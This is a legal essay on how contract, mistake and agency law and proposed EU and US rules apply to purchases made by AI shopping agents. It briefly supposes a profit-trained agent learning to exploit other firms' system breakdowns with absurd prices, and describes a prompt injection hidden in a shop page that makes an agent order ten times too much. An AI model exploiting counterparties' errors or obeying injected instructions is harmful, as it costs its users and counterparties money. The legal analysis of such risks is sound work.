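Suppose B2C2 had used a learned agent, trained by another company, and had told it to keep quoting prices for ether and avoid losses. When the offers on the exchange run out, the agent asks for 10 bitcoin per ether. Nobody chose that number or decided to have a fallback price.

The majority's rule might not apply to autonomous AI, because it covers only deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The Court of Appeal added that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, similarly describes deterministic algorithms as applying pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions. But a trained model can be deterministic even if nobody wrote its rules.

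A better question is whether a person fixed the response in advance, since that was why the court examined Boonen's mind. Thorley saw that the law would have to develop for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own", but left that for a later case.

The engineers who trained the agent would be the nearest equivalent to Boonen, the programmer. They may never have heard of Quoine, and they could not explain the choice of 10 bitcoin as he did. On the majority's test, B2C2 would keep its profit more easily than in the real case, because there would be no suspicious line of code to ask about.

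The engineers might occasionally know something relevant. If they trained the agent in simulated markets where other firms' systems sometimes broke down, and rewarded it for profit, it could learn to ask absurd prices whenever offers ran out. Engineers who noticed this and released the agent anyway would have foreseen the type of mistake. But they would work for the developer, and it is not obvious why B2C2 should be responsible for what another company's staff knew. The Singapore judges did not have to consider this because Boonen was both B2C2's programmer and its director.

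The majority also allowed for the knowledge of the person running the program, and this part of its rule adapts better to learned agents. Thorley's blender analogy supports this. Someone who gives a learned agent a task is more like the cook than like a person who merely switches on a trading program, because her instructions help determine what the agent does.

The people running B2C2's software monitored it only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so they would have known nothing at 11.52 p.m. The result would change if the records showed that the agent had already made windfall profits from breakdowns on other exchanges and that B2C2 had left it running. B2C2 would then have known the type of mistake its agent tended to exploit.

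The weakness of this test is that it rewards people for not checking what their programs do. Singapore's courts treat deliberate blindness as actual knowledge, so a firm that avoided reading its logs because it suspected what they contained would be treated as knowing. But that rule would not apply to a shopper who uses an agent to save time and has no reason to check what it does overnight.

Mance's test, based on a reasonable trader's view, works almost unchanged. The price is still 250 times the market rate, and any trader would still see that something was wrong. A judge would not need to know who trained the agent or how it arrived at the price. American law is probably closer to this test than the majority's rule is, because having reason to know of the mistake can be enough.

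The test is less useful when there is no market price to compare. In the earlier camera example, the buyer's agent gave up her right of return in exchange for a spare battery. That might be an error or what a buyer in a hurry wanted, and a reasonable shopkeeper could not tell which from the order. Mance was also dealing with a party who recognised the error as soon as he saw it. Mance left open whether a court should help where the other side ought to have recognised the error but would not have done so.

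**Knowledge imputed from the agent.** Suppose a shop mistakenly lists a new $950 camera at $95. At three in the morning, a buyer's agent with a $100 spending limit finds the listing. It checks other shops' prices, writes in its working notes that the listing is probably an error, and buys the camera before the shop can correct the price.

If she had done this herself, she would be in the same position as the people who bought the printers, and the shop could refuse to deliver. But she was asleep, and the agent's developer knew nothing about the listing. On a test that considers only what she and the developer knew, she can keep the camera. Mance's test might help the shop, although a reasonable buyer could perhaps take $95 for a clearance price. The most direct evidence of knowledge is in the agent's notes, but a court could use it against her only if it treated the agent's findings as her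 own knowledge.

### Imputed knowledge and its limits

Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing the material facts that her agent learns. Otherwise a business could send an employee to buy a mispriced printer and then say that its directors were unaware of the mistake.

DeMott does not think software is its user's legal agent. But, as Mik reports, she suggests that applying the doctrine to AI agents could "simplify litigation" and reduce the legal effects of the systems' opacity. The other side could show what information had reached the software, and the law would attribute it to the company, so the other side would no longer have to prove what a particular person there had read or understood.

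This would fill much of the gap that *Quoine* leaves. The camera buyer's ignorance would not protect her, and a firm would gain nothing by leaving its agent unsupervised.

Mik doubts that the doctrine, which was made for knowledge in human brains, can be transferred to "knowledge" stored in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Such knowledge is hard to extract, and people could argue endlessly about whether software can know anything. The user also risks being deemed to know everything the agent knows. A model trained on a large part of the Internet has processed an enormous number of facts, including many unrelated to its task.

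Mik's doubt is convincing for facts that are only in the model's weights. The camera buyer's agent may have been trained on reviews that mention the usual price of $950, but this does not show that the price affected the purchase. A year later, an expert might get the model to state the price by asking a suitable question, but that would be weak evidence that the model used it when buying the camera.

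The doubt is much weaker for information the agent handled during the task. The prices it fetched from other shops, the messages it received and the notes it wrote are ordinary timestamped records. A court could impute these by asking what a human assistant with the same documents would have realised, without deciding whether the software knew anything in a philosophical sense. This would keep the useful part of DeMott's suggestion, and requiring the fact to be material to the task would exclude most of the rest. Judges would need to treat the notes with care, since they may not contain the real reason for a choice, but they are used to doing the same with people's own explanations.

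The same approach would help when the buyer makes the mistake. In the earlier $5,000 workstation example, the shop would probably lose if the agent had sent its $500 limit with the order. That conclusion is straightforward if an employee reads the message. If the shop's software receives it and ships the computer anyway, somebody has to decide whether the shop knew about the limit.

Under section 15 of UETA, an electronic record can be received even if no individual is aware of it, but receiving a message is not the same as knowing what it says. Under the *Quoine* majority's test, a court would ask whether the shop's programmer had foreseen that buyers' agents might exceed their limits. If the programmer had never written code to read a spending limit, the shop might escape responsibility for a warning on its server. Treating the shop as knowing what the message says seems clearly better,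 and does not require the shop's software to be intelligent.

Imputing an agent's knowledge to its user can also hurt a user who needs relief. If the law treats the camera buyer as knowing whatever her agent processed, it may treat her as knowing that the agent offered to waive her right of return, and she could then hardly claim that the term was a mistake. To avoid this, a court would have to impute the agent's knowledge to her for the other side's benefit, but not when deciding what she herself believed. Agency law has exceptions that might support this distinction, notably for an agent who acts against the principal's interests, but they were made for disloyal people. A program that waives a right because it misjudged what its user wants is not disloyal in that sense.

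## Who can undo an error when software does the buying

Under the law of mistake, a party who erred usually has to show what the other side knew or should have known, which is difficult when two programs made the deal. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo some errors she makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent without having to show this. The right does very little for a person whose own software does the buying.

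### Section 10 of UETA

Suppose a buyer wants 12 boxes of coffee at $20 each, but the order goes through for 120. Her bill is $2,400 instead of $240.

Section 10 covers only a "change or error" that occurs in a transmission between the parties. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explained the two words with an order for widgets. If the buyer orders 100 and her computer system turns the number into 1,000, a change has occurred. If she types 1,000 herself and sends the order before noticing, she has made an error. Other mistakes, such as misjudging how much coffee an office drinks, go to the general law. (A typing slip happens before anything is transmitted, so "transmission" is a loose description of it, but the drafters clearly meant to include it.)

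The section's first rule concerns security procedures, which the act defines broadly enough to include encryption, a callback or any other acknowledgement that helps to detect errors. If the parties have agreed to use such a procedure and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a faulty record, provided the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. Suppose the buyer and her supplier have agreed that he will query any order above 50 boxes and wait for her answer. If he ships a mistaken order for 120 without asking, she can avoid it. The rule applies whether a person or a machine caused the error.

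The second rule is the error-correction right. It applies when an individual makes an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, and that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She can avoid the effect of the record if, on learning of the error, she meets three conditions:

1. She promptly tells the other person about the error and that she did not intend to be bound.
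2. She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other person tells her to.
3. She has not used it or received any benefit or value from it.

The third condition is strict. A buyer who makes a pot of coffee from one box before counting the rest may lose the right to undo any of the order. If she bought information, the drafters thought access alone would be a benefit, even if she returned every copy. They would also refuse relief if the goods changed in value before she could return them, because the return would no longer put the seller back where he started.

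The drafters treated automated transactions differently because they happen quickly. Two people can usually correct a slip before either has acted on it, but an automated shop may already have shipped the goods. The drafters also wanted to encourage businesses to build in safeguards. A shop can avoid the rule by showing a confirmation screen with the details of the order, or by sending back a confirmation that the customer has to accept. A buyer who sees "120 boxes, $2,400" and presses the button anyway has had a chance to correct the error, so she cannot use the rule to undo the order.

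The incentive addressed a real problem. Kaner cited a May 1999 talk by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, whose research had found that only about 20% of Internet users could fill out and submit a web form.

If neither rule applies, the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake, govern the dispute under the third rule. The fourth prevents the parties from contracting out of the error-correction right or the reference to the law of mistake. A shop therefore cannot remove the right in its terms and conditions, although it can keep the right from applying by adding a screen that lets buyers correct errors.

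### The parallel rules

Other legislators adopted similar rules for errors, with differences in who could use them and what they could do.

| Instrument | Who it protects | What the other side's system should offer | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 10 (1999) | Any individual | An opportunity to prevent or correct the error | The individual may avoid the effect of the record |
| UCITA (1999) | Consumers | A reasonable method to detect and correct or avoid the error | The message does not bind the consumer |
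| EU Directive on electronic commerce, article 11 (2000) | Anyone who orders online, unless businesses agree otherwise | Appropriate, effective and accessible means to identify and correct input errors before ordering | National law decides |
| UN convention, article 14 (2005) | A natural person, or the business she acts for | An opportunity to correct the error | She may withdraw the part of the message that contains the error |

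Like UETA, UCITA and the UN convention require prompt notice and deny relief to someone who has already benefited from what she received.

Kaner compared the drafts of the two American acts and found a weakness in each. UCITA's defence covered only consumers, although lawyers and teachers also make mistakes when they buy things for work. UETA protected every individual, but it required only some opportunity to correct an error, not a reasonable one, so a shop that showed the quantity in small grey type might satisfy the act. Kaner wanted everyone to have the defence and every shop to provide a reasonable way to correct errors.

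The convention's right to withdraw part of a message is of limited use to the coffee buyer. Article 14 gives her no right to replace the figure 120 with 12. If she withdraws the figure, her order has no quantity, and there may be no contract left.

Article 11 of the directive requires member states to make businesses give customers a way to correct errors before ordering, but it does not itself give customers a right to cancel. Britain added that right when it implemented the directive in 2002, allowing customers to rescind the contract unless a court ordered otherwise. Article 11 exempts contracts made entirely by email or "equivalent individual communications". A shop whose AI system sells by chat might try to rely on that exemption, though no individual would be writing the shop's messages.

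An EU consumer needs these rules less, because she can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. She could usually cancel the coffee order this way, whoever made the error. The right excludes accommodation for specific dates, so it would not help the user whose agent booked a hotel in Queens, even if EU law applied to the booking.

All four instruments help a person who makes an error while entering an order into someone else's system, but none gives the same help when a system acting on the person's behalf makes the error.

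### Twelve boxes or 120

In the simplest case, the buyer types 120 by mistake on the shop's website. If the shop has no confirmation screen, she can return all 120 boxes under UETA and owe nothing. If it has one and she clicked past it, she must rely on the law of mistake. An order for 120 boxes might surprise a small coffee roaster, but it would probably look normal to an office supplier, which could hold her to the $2,400.

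The result changes if she tells her own AI agent to buy 12 boxes and the agent orders 120. Paragraph 2 gives her no right to cancel, even if the shop had no confirmation screen, because the error was made by her own agent and not by her. A confirmation screen would probably not have helped anyway. A person can catch the error because she remembers wanting 12, but an agent that has wrongly settled on 120 has no reason to object when the shop repeats that number. The buyer owes $2,400 unless the law of mistake or the shop's returns policy lets her undo the purchase.

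The buyer might have a better argument under the security-procedure rule, which covers errors by machines. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions several protocols that companies are developing for purchases by agents. Suppose one of these attached a signed copy of the buyer's instruction to every order and required the shop to compare the two. If a shop agreed to the protocol but skipped the comparison, it would have failed to follow an agreed procedure for detecting errors, and the buyer could avoid the order.

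The shop might reply that the agent chose the wrong number before sending anything, so no error occurred in transmission. But the drafters gave a nearly identical case as an example of a change, in which a buyer's system altered the buyer's number. The buyer's argument is untested, and it requires a procedure that both sides agreed to use. A shopper whose agent finds an unfamiliar shop may have no such agreement.

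If the *shop's* agent errs, the buyer hardly needs a right of cancellation. Suppose she orders 12 boxes, and the shop's agent reads this as 120, ships them and charges her card $2,400. She offered to buy only 12, so under American sales law she can keep those, reject the other 108 and recover the extra $2,160. The shop has less protection if its agent errs in her favour. If the agent offered the coffee at $2 a box instead of $20, the shop could not use paragraph 2, which protects only individuals who err, and would have to prove a mistake under the general law.

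The hardest case arises when the seller supplies the buyer's agent. Suppose a customer asks the AI assistant in the coffee shop's app for 12 boxes, and it orders 120 from the shop. If the assistant is the shop's agent, the shop's own system misread her request, and she owes $240. If it is her agent, it ordered too much on her behalf, and she owes $2,400. UETA has no test for deciding whose agent it is. Its definition of an electronic agent does not address the question. The official comments call the agent the tool of the person who employs it, but either the shop or the customer could be that person.

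The assistant is probably best treated as the shop's electronic agent. The shop built or bought it, decides how it works, and could easily have made it repeat the order to the buyer before placing it. This view also gives the buyer the error-correction right if she types 120 into the chat by mistake, because she would be dealing with another person's electronic agent. If the shop's terms say that the assistant acts only for the customer, a court could well refuse to enforce that clause where it would remove the right, since the act does not allow the parties to vary that right.

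Some agents come from a company that is neither the buyer nor the seller. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, which sends a customer's payment and delivery details to another merchant so the customer can buy that merchant's goods without leaving Amazon. It would be harsh to hold the merchant responsible for an agent it did not choose, and almost as harsh to treat the customer as the person who runs the agent.

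### The Future of Privacy Forum's reading

The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 much more generously. It concludes that individuals may avoid transactions their shopping agents enter into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, "even if the user made the error".

The enacted text does not support that conclusion as a general rule. Paragraph 2 covers only a user's own error, made in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". A user who gives a wrong instruction to a shopping service could argue that the agent belongs to the company that provides it, which is another person. But the paragraph also requires her to notify "the other person" who received the electronic record and to return the goods to that person. In an ordinary coffee sale, that person is the shop, so the provider would fit the paragraph only if it was also the seller.

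A more ingenious argument starts from the comment to section 9, under which an electronic agent's actions are those of its user. If the agent's order is the user's act, the agent's error might also be the user's error, made in dealing with the shop's machine.

The definitions seem to prevent this. An electronic agent, by definition, works without review or action "by an individual", so it would be odd to treat its error as an individual's. The drafters' comment supports the same reading, though a court does not have to follow it. They wrote that paragraph 2 "applies only to errors made by individuals", and they classed an electronic agent's error as a system error for the other rules, but they were most likely thinking of the *seller's* agent at that point.

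The generous reading would also help fewer users than one might expect, because most shops already show a confirmation page. A shop could argue that this page provided a chance to correct the error and that the user's agent clicked through it. A court would then have to decide whether a page shown only to software gave the user that chance.

The Future of Privacy Forum has a stronger argument when the assistant belongs to the seller, but its advice is sensible either way. It recommends confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on the size of purchases, any of which could stop the order for 120 boxes before it reached the shop. But an agent's provider has less legal reason to offer these safeguards than the Forum suggests, because section 10 usually would not have let the user cancel the order even without them.

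UETA's drafters thought that whoever runs the machine should build in the safeguards. When the machine shops for the buyer, the company best placed to do this is usually not a party to the sale. UETA gives that company no incentive to do so, because the most a party can lose under section 10 is the contract. Two 2026 proposals would regulate such companies directly.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

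In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, the German law professor Christoph Busch argued that EU consumer law assumes a human buyer. For example, a consumer must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges her to pay, and nobody has settled whether an agent can do this for her. The existing rules also give little guidance on how the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader should share the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

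Busch thought legislators should first settle whether contracts made through agents are valid, then distinguish agents that must ask permission at each step from those that act alone. Busch acknowledged the danger of regulating an uncertain technology too early, but considered waiting riskier.

The European Commission presented its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. The act would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, and the 27 national laws that implement it, with a single regulation that applies directly. It would also add rules on matters such as manipulative design and influencer marketing. Articles 3, 26 and 27 cover shopping agents.

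Article 3 defines an automated system as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including making contracts, without needing human intervention. Lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry explain in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that this includes AI systems under human oversight. Dolejš writes in the Czech trade article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the definition is independent of the one in the EU's AI Act and may also cover simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A system would still meet the definition even if the user approved every purchase.

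Article 26 applies to traders that make such systems available to consumers. It would cover both an independent shopping agent and a shop's own assistant, so for these duties nobody would have to decide whose agent the coffee app's assistant was. When the consumer first used the system, she would have to choose one of three settings:

1. She confirms every contract that the agent proposes.
2. She confirms only some contracts, using criteria she sets herself, such as a maximum price.
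3. She confirms none, and the agent makes contracts alone.

She could change the setting at any time, and the trader would have to send her a lasting record of her choice. The agent would have to give her the main details, including the price and the seller's identity, before asking her for confirmation.

A price limit would work well for the coffee order. If the buyer told the agent to ask about anything over $300, it could order 12 boxes for $240 without asking her, but would have to ask before ordering 120 for $2,400. The limit would not catch an order for 12 boxes of the wrong coffee. And if she had chosen full autonomy, the order for 120 could go through without her seeing it. The recitals provide that using an agent does not waive her consumer rights, so she would presumably keep the 14-day right to cancel. The confirmation rules do not require a provider that respected her setting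 to pay for its agent's error.

The proposal is stricter about conflicts of interest. Under article 26(4)(b), an agent whose provider earns money by suggesting a purchase, or has some other conflict of interest involving the seller, must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if she has chosen full autonomy. The William Fry lawyers describe the clause as a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". An agent funded by subscriptions could still buy without asking, but Daydream, the shopping service with the 20% commission, would presumably have to ask about most of its sales.

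This clause might also prevent errors unrelated to loyalty. A shop's own assistant seems to have a conflict of interest whenever it proposes the shop's coffee. If the clause covers this conflict, the buyer would see "120 boxes, $2,400" before the purchase and notice the wrong quantity. But people who have to approve many ordinary purchases may stop reading the prompts.

Article 27 would relax disclosure duties when both sides of a transaction are automated. This fits Busch's point that legislators designed disclosure rules around the limits of human attention, which software does not share. The change helps the consumer only if her agent uses the information as she would have wanted.

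Busch also warned that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but gives their agents no equivalent protection. One danger is prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page for an AI system to follow. If the coffee shop's page contained a hidden instruction to order ten times as much, a confirmation prompt might reveal the larger order, but a buyer who had chosen to skip confirmation would find out only when the coffee arrived. An American court could correct the error fairly easily under the law of mistake, because the shop would have caused it.

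EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that a breach of the new duties would be an unfair practice in itself. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases. But the Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act came into force. Article 26 would not cover financial services.

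### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as a bill, S. 5051, on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The draft is mainly meant to promote competition. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let users of large online platforms appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop and manage accounts for them on the same terms as a user. A platform would count as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

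In return for access, section 3(g) would impose duties on the software like those of a human agent. The software must not manage a user's purchases in a way that benefits itself at her expense, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that she can see on request. It must not pass her authority to another company's agent without her specific permission.

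If a user asked for 12 boxes and her agent bought 120, the agent would plainly have failed to follow her directions, and the records would help her prove it. But the draft places these duties on the agent, which is software and cannot pay for anything. The company that provides the agent must maintain "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance, and the agent's violations count as the company's own only if they form a "pattern or practice". A company with good testing procedures might not be responsible for a single bad order.

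The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would register providers and enforce the act. It would treat a violation as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices and count each affected user separately when setting fines. The agency can ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks such a rule, but it is unlikely to bring a case over one delivery of coffee.

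The American draft goes further than the European proposal on self-dealing. In Marla's case, her agent paid $350 for a phonograph that another shop sold for $300. If the agent's provider earned a commission on the more expensive sale, the European rule would require the agent to disclose this and ask her, and she could agree without looking for a cheaper shop. Under the American draft, the agent could not favour its own interest at her expense, and section 3(g)(3) would prevent her from waiving that duty by contract, terms of service or any other form of consent. Terms that contradicted the duties would also be disregarded in deciding what she could reasonably expect. This resembles UETA's ban on contracting out of the error-correction right, but it restricts the agent's provider instead of the shop.

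Davis Wright Tremaine found two large gaps in the bill. The bill does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, and it does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent makes a mistake. Even if the coffee buyer's agent had broken every duty in section 3(g), the seller could still demand $2,400 from her under ordinary contract law, and she would have to seek help from the provider or the Federal Trade Commission.

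The bill also assumes that agents will enter platforms through a separate interface. According to the firm, the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user, as Perplexity's Assistant does when it shops on Amazon. Platforms would find it harder to recognise such agents, check their registration or cut off their access.

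## Technology-neutral or specific drafting

Technology-specific drafting builds a rule around a named technique, type of product or technical measure. The AI AGENT Act, for example, is written for agents that enter large platforms through a separate interface, so it may not cover an agent that uses its owner's browser. UETA's definition of an electronic agent is technology-neutral and covers both kinds of agent, because it depends only on the absence of human review.

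Technology-neutral drafting was already the preferred style for computer law in the 1990s, and UETA's committee adopted it as a principle. According to Gabriel, the committee also committed to "technology-sensitivity", which suggests that its members expected to take some account of technical differences.

### The case for neutral rules

The usual argument for neutrality is that neutral rules last longer, since a legislature cannot amend statutes every time engineers change their methods. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, weighs this durability against legal certainty. A law should be abstract enough to survive technical change but definite enough that people know their legal position. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty, and how much room there is for interpretation. Koops suggests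 combining general rules with more concrete ones and evaluating them periodically.

By these criteria, UETA's committee made a reasonable choice. Online trade was changing fast, which favoured general wording, but businesses urgently needed to know that their contracts would be valid. The committee gave a firm answer about validity and left most other questions to existing law. It did not provide for the more detailed rules or the periodic evaluation that Koops recommends.

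*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that supporters of neutrality used the word in different senses, and questioned whether it was as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". A legislature seeking neutrality might want to apply the same rule to paper and electronic documents, to avoid favouring one electronic method over another, or to write a law that will still work for methods nobody has invented.

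A statute can be technology-neutral in one of these senses but not in another. UETA favors no electronic signature method over others. But its error-correction right treats electronic and paper dealings differently, protecting a customer who mistypes an order on a website but not one who makes the same mistake in a letter.

### Bennett Moses on laws that last

Writing a law that will work for future inventions is the most ambitious kind of neutrality. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, argues that careful wording can rarely achieve it alone. The article identifies four ways in which new technology causes trouble for existing law:

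1. **A new activity may need rules of its own.** There were no traffic laws before the wheel.
2. **An existing rule may become uncertain.** A legislator in 1800 would hardly have wondered whether "mother" meant the woman who gave birth or the genetic parent.
3. **A rule may cover too much or too little.** American courts once admitted certain business records as evidence only if they were originals or first permanent copies, but computer systems constantly overwrote the originals.
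4. **The reason for a rule may disappear.** When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, stations could avoid interference only by using different frequencies. Later techniques let them share one.

Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show the limits of drafting. A law that requires anti-lock brakes discriminates against other brakes that work equally well. A legislature can avoid this by requiring every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. But a new kind of car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits might fail this test even though it is safe. More abstract wording would cover more inventions, until the law only required everyone to "act so as to preserve human life". This would cover every possible car but give manufacturers no practical guidance.

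Bennett Moses concludes that drafters should choose the most general goal that still lets a law work in practice. Agencies, courts and law reform bodies then have to deal with the problems that remain.

UETA's error-correction right, like a stopping-distance rule for brakes, specifies a result and leaves the method open. Rather than require shops to show a confirmation screen, the drafters referred to an "opportunity" to prevent or correct an error, which a voice prompt could also provide. But the rule assumes that a person is dealing with somebody else's machine, so it doesn't help a buyer whose own agent orders 120 boxes of coffee when she asked for 12. An even more general rule that released people from any order they did not want would cover her, but it would make ordinary sales unreliable.

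### Greenberg's case against neutrality

Brad Greenberg went further in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), arguing that a neutral law can cause harm by covering new technology exactly as its drafters intended. His example was the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarises Greenberg's four objections:

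- **Prediction.** Legislators who cannot foresee a technology also cannot foresee the costs of applying an old law to it. A farmer might imagine a sharper plough but not the combustion engine.
- **Penumbra.** General words have a wide area of doubt around them. People may litigate there for years because Congress assumes that a neutral law needs no updating.
- **Perspective.** Judges disagree about which features of a technology matter. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different legal grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs.
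- **Pretence.** Applying old rules to new businesses may favour the established companies for which Congress wrote those rules.

The objection about prediction is the most serious for UETA. Its definition covered AI shopping agents as soon as they appeared, before any legislature had considered whether a user should pay for a purchase that no person had chosen. The problem of perspective arose under a different statute, in Amazon's case against Perplexity. The trial judge focused on whose permission Perplexity had, and the appeals court on whose computer was communicating with Amazon's. The objection about established companies seems weaker, since UETA mostly helped online sellers compete with businesses that used paper.

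Greenberg wanted Congress to list categories of technology that copyright would cover. An agency would decide whether a new technology was equivalent to one on the list. If it was not, its maker would usually pay a fee set by the agency, but the copyright owner could not shut the technology down.

Linford agrees with much of the criticism but doubts the solution. A list of categories would replace one uncertain boundary with several, and the agency would have to make the same difficult comparisons judges make now. A similar list for electronic agents in 1999 might have included EDI systems, web order forms, price-comparison programs and bidding programs. A modern shopping agent can do parts of all four jobs, so it is unclear which category's rules would apply.

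### Neutral scope and neutral remedies

Drafters can more easily meet Greenberg's objection about prediction if they separate a law's scope from its remedy. The scope determines which systems or transactions the law covers, while the remedy determines what happens to the people involved, such as whether a buyer can cancel an order. A law with a technology-neutral scope can still provide different remedies in different cases.

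UETA's rules on forming contracts and correcting errors both use its broad definition of an electronic agent. The formation rule has worked well for new kinds of software because it only removes one objection to the contract and leaves the terms to other law. The error rule has more specific consequences, which suit a customer filling in a web form much better than one who uses her own agent.

A technology-neutral scope is usually the safer choice. If a statute leaves out a new technology, courts may be unable to apply it even when that would be sensible. Remedies need more attention to technical detail, because the person best able to prevent a loss may change with the technology. The shop was often best able to prevent a loss when a buyer used a web form, but when a buyer uses an AI agent, it may be the agent's provider.

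### Utah's digital signatures

Electronic signatures are a natural way to compare the two styles. Utah's Digital Signature Act became law on 9 March 1995. Biddle describes it as complex and ambitious in *Misplaced Priorities*. According to Deseret News' *Utah Law Making Digital Waves Around World*, the state courts initiated the act, wanting a secure way to authenticate electronic documents. Banks wanted to protect financial transactions, and the American Bar Association hoped to develop the act into a model for other places.

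The act was built around public-key cryptography, which works as follows:

1. The signer's software creates two mathematically related keys. She keeps the private key secret and lets others have the public key.
2. A company or public body called a certification authority checks who she is and issues a certificate connecting her to the public key.
3. When she signs a contract, her software calculates a short "fingerprint" of the text and processes it with the private key.
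4. The recipient's software uses the public key to check the result. If anyone has changed even a comma in the contract, the check fails.

Utah's legislature set up licensing for certification authorities, wrote rules for online databases of certificates, and gave legal force to signatures made under this system.

FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* reports that supporters of biometric methods, such as fingerprint readers, thought laws specifying public-key cryptography would discourage innovation. They also pointed out that a few companies owned the patents on it. Biddle (1997), in *Legislating Market Winners*, objected that such laws imposed a particular view of electronic commerce. Biddle wanted legislatures to remove specific legal barriers and let the market develop.

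Melling replied in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* that a legislature could avoid picking winners by writing default rules that people could replace by contract. That would work for companies with a continuing relationship, but a certificate system is most useful to strangers, who often have no earlier contract in which to choose a different rule.

Gabriel recalls that when the commissioners authorised the UETA project in August 1996, they had been considering suggestions for a uniform act similar to several states' digital signature laws. They instead produced an act under which any electronic sound, symbol or process can be a signature if a person adopts it intending to sign. Winn and Pullen report that the committee also gave more secure methods no special legal weight.

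Congress then made neutrality a condition in E-SIGN for states that replace the federal rules with their own alternatives instead of the official text of UETA. Those alternatives must not require a specific technology or give one "greater legal status or effect". E-SIGN is not perfectly neutral itself. Its consumer rules, for example, generally do not accept a recorded phone call as an electronic record. *The Electronic Signatures Act* (Freedman, 2001) criticised E-SIGN's provisions as confusing and its standards as inconsistent.

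Utah adopted UETA in 2000 but kept its older Digital Signature Act, so both laws were in force for about six years. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) had already begun to scale back the older law by allowing, rather than requiring, the state office that registered companies to act as a certification authority. Utah repealed the act in March 2006, eleven years after it became law.

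The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the act's conflict with UETA and E-SIGN and to public-key technology's failure to catch on in the state. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, as introduced, repealed 29 sections. It also amended 12 others that referred to digital signatures, including provisions on limited liability companies and on licences to handle controlled drugs.

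Comparing UETA with Utah's law is an imperfect test of neutral drafting, though the result appears to clearly favour it. A national organisation promoted the same UETA text in every state, and a federal statute encouraged its adoption. Utah was a single state, and its system would have become more useful as more people joined. Utah's system also needed certification authorities, and its users had to obtain certificates and protect their private keys, while under UETA a person could sign by typing her name.

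Biddle thought digital signature laws remained popular partly because their infrastructure suited supporters of key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of people's encryption keys. Key escrow was controversial because it could give the government access to private messages. A simpler law allowing electronic signatures did not raise that issue.

The two laws also addressed different problems. UETA established that an electronic signature could be legally valid, but left the parties to prove who had made it. In *Ruiz*, the car dealer lost because it could not show that its employee had typed his name. A digital signature with a certificate might have made that easier to prove, although somebody else could still have used his key.

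Utah's choice of public-key cryptography was technically reasonable. Browsers still use certificates to check the identity of websites, and a payment protocol for AI agents that Google announced in 2025 relies on cryptographically signed records of what the user has authorised. But Utah also required an expensive set of institutions for using the technique, so its experience is better evidence against legislating a whole business model than against ever naming a technique.

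### California's computing threshold

Legislatures writing AI laws again face the choice between neutral and specific drafting, and some have used a numerical threshold to define which models they cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning.

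California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish certain information when they release a new frontier model, and generally to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law is specific about scope but fairly neutral about what developers must do, since it does not require a particular testing method.

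Engineers often estimate the computing used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text or other data) and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations,

which is below the threshold. Doubling the number of tokens would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26 and put the model above it. The second model would probably be better, but nothing about its abilities would show where the legal line was.

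The threshold has advantages. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts training, so it knows which duties to expect. A court doesn't have to decide whether a model is "powerful" or "dangerous". Training with more computing power has also tended to produce more capable models, so computing power was a reasonable substitute for capability, which is much harder to measure.

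Researchers have repeatedly improved algorithms to reach the same performance with less training computation, so a fixed number of operations corresponds to greater capability over time.

SB 53's definition could therefore miss some very capable models. If training methods become twice as efficient each year, developers who need 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model today could train an equally capable one with 5 × 10^25 in two years, and the new model would fall outside the definition.

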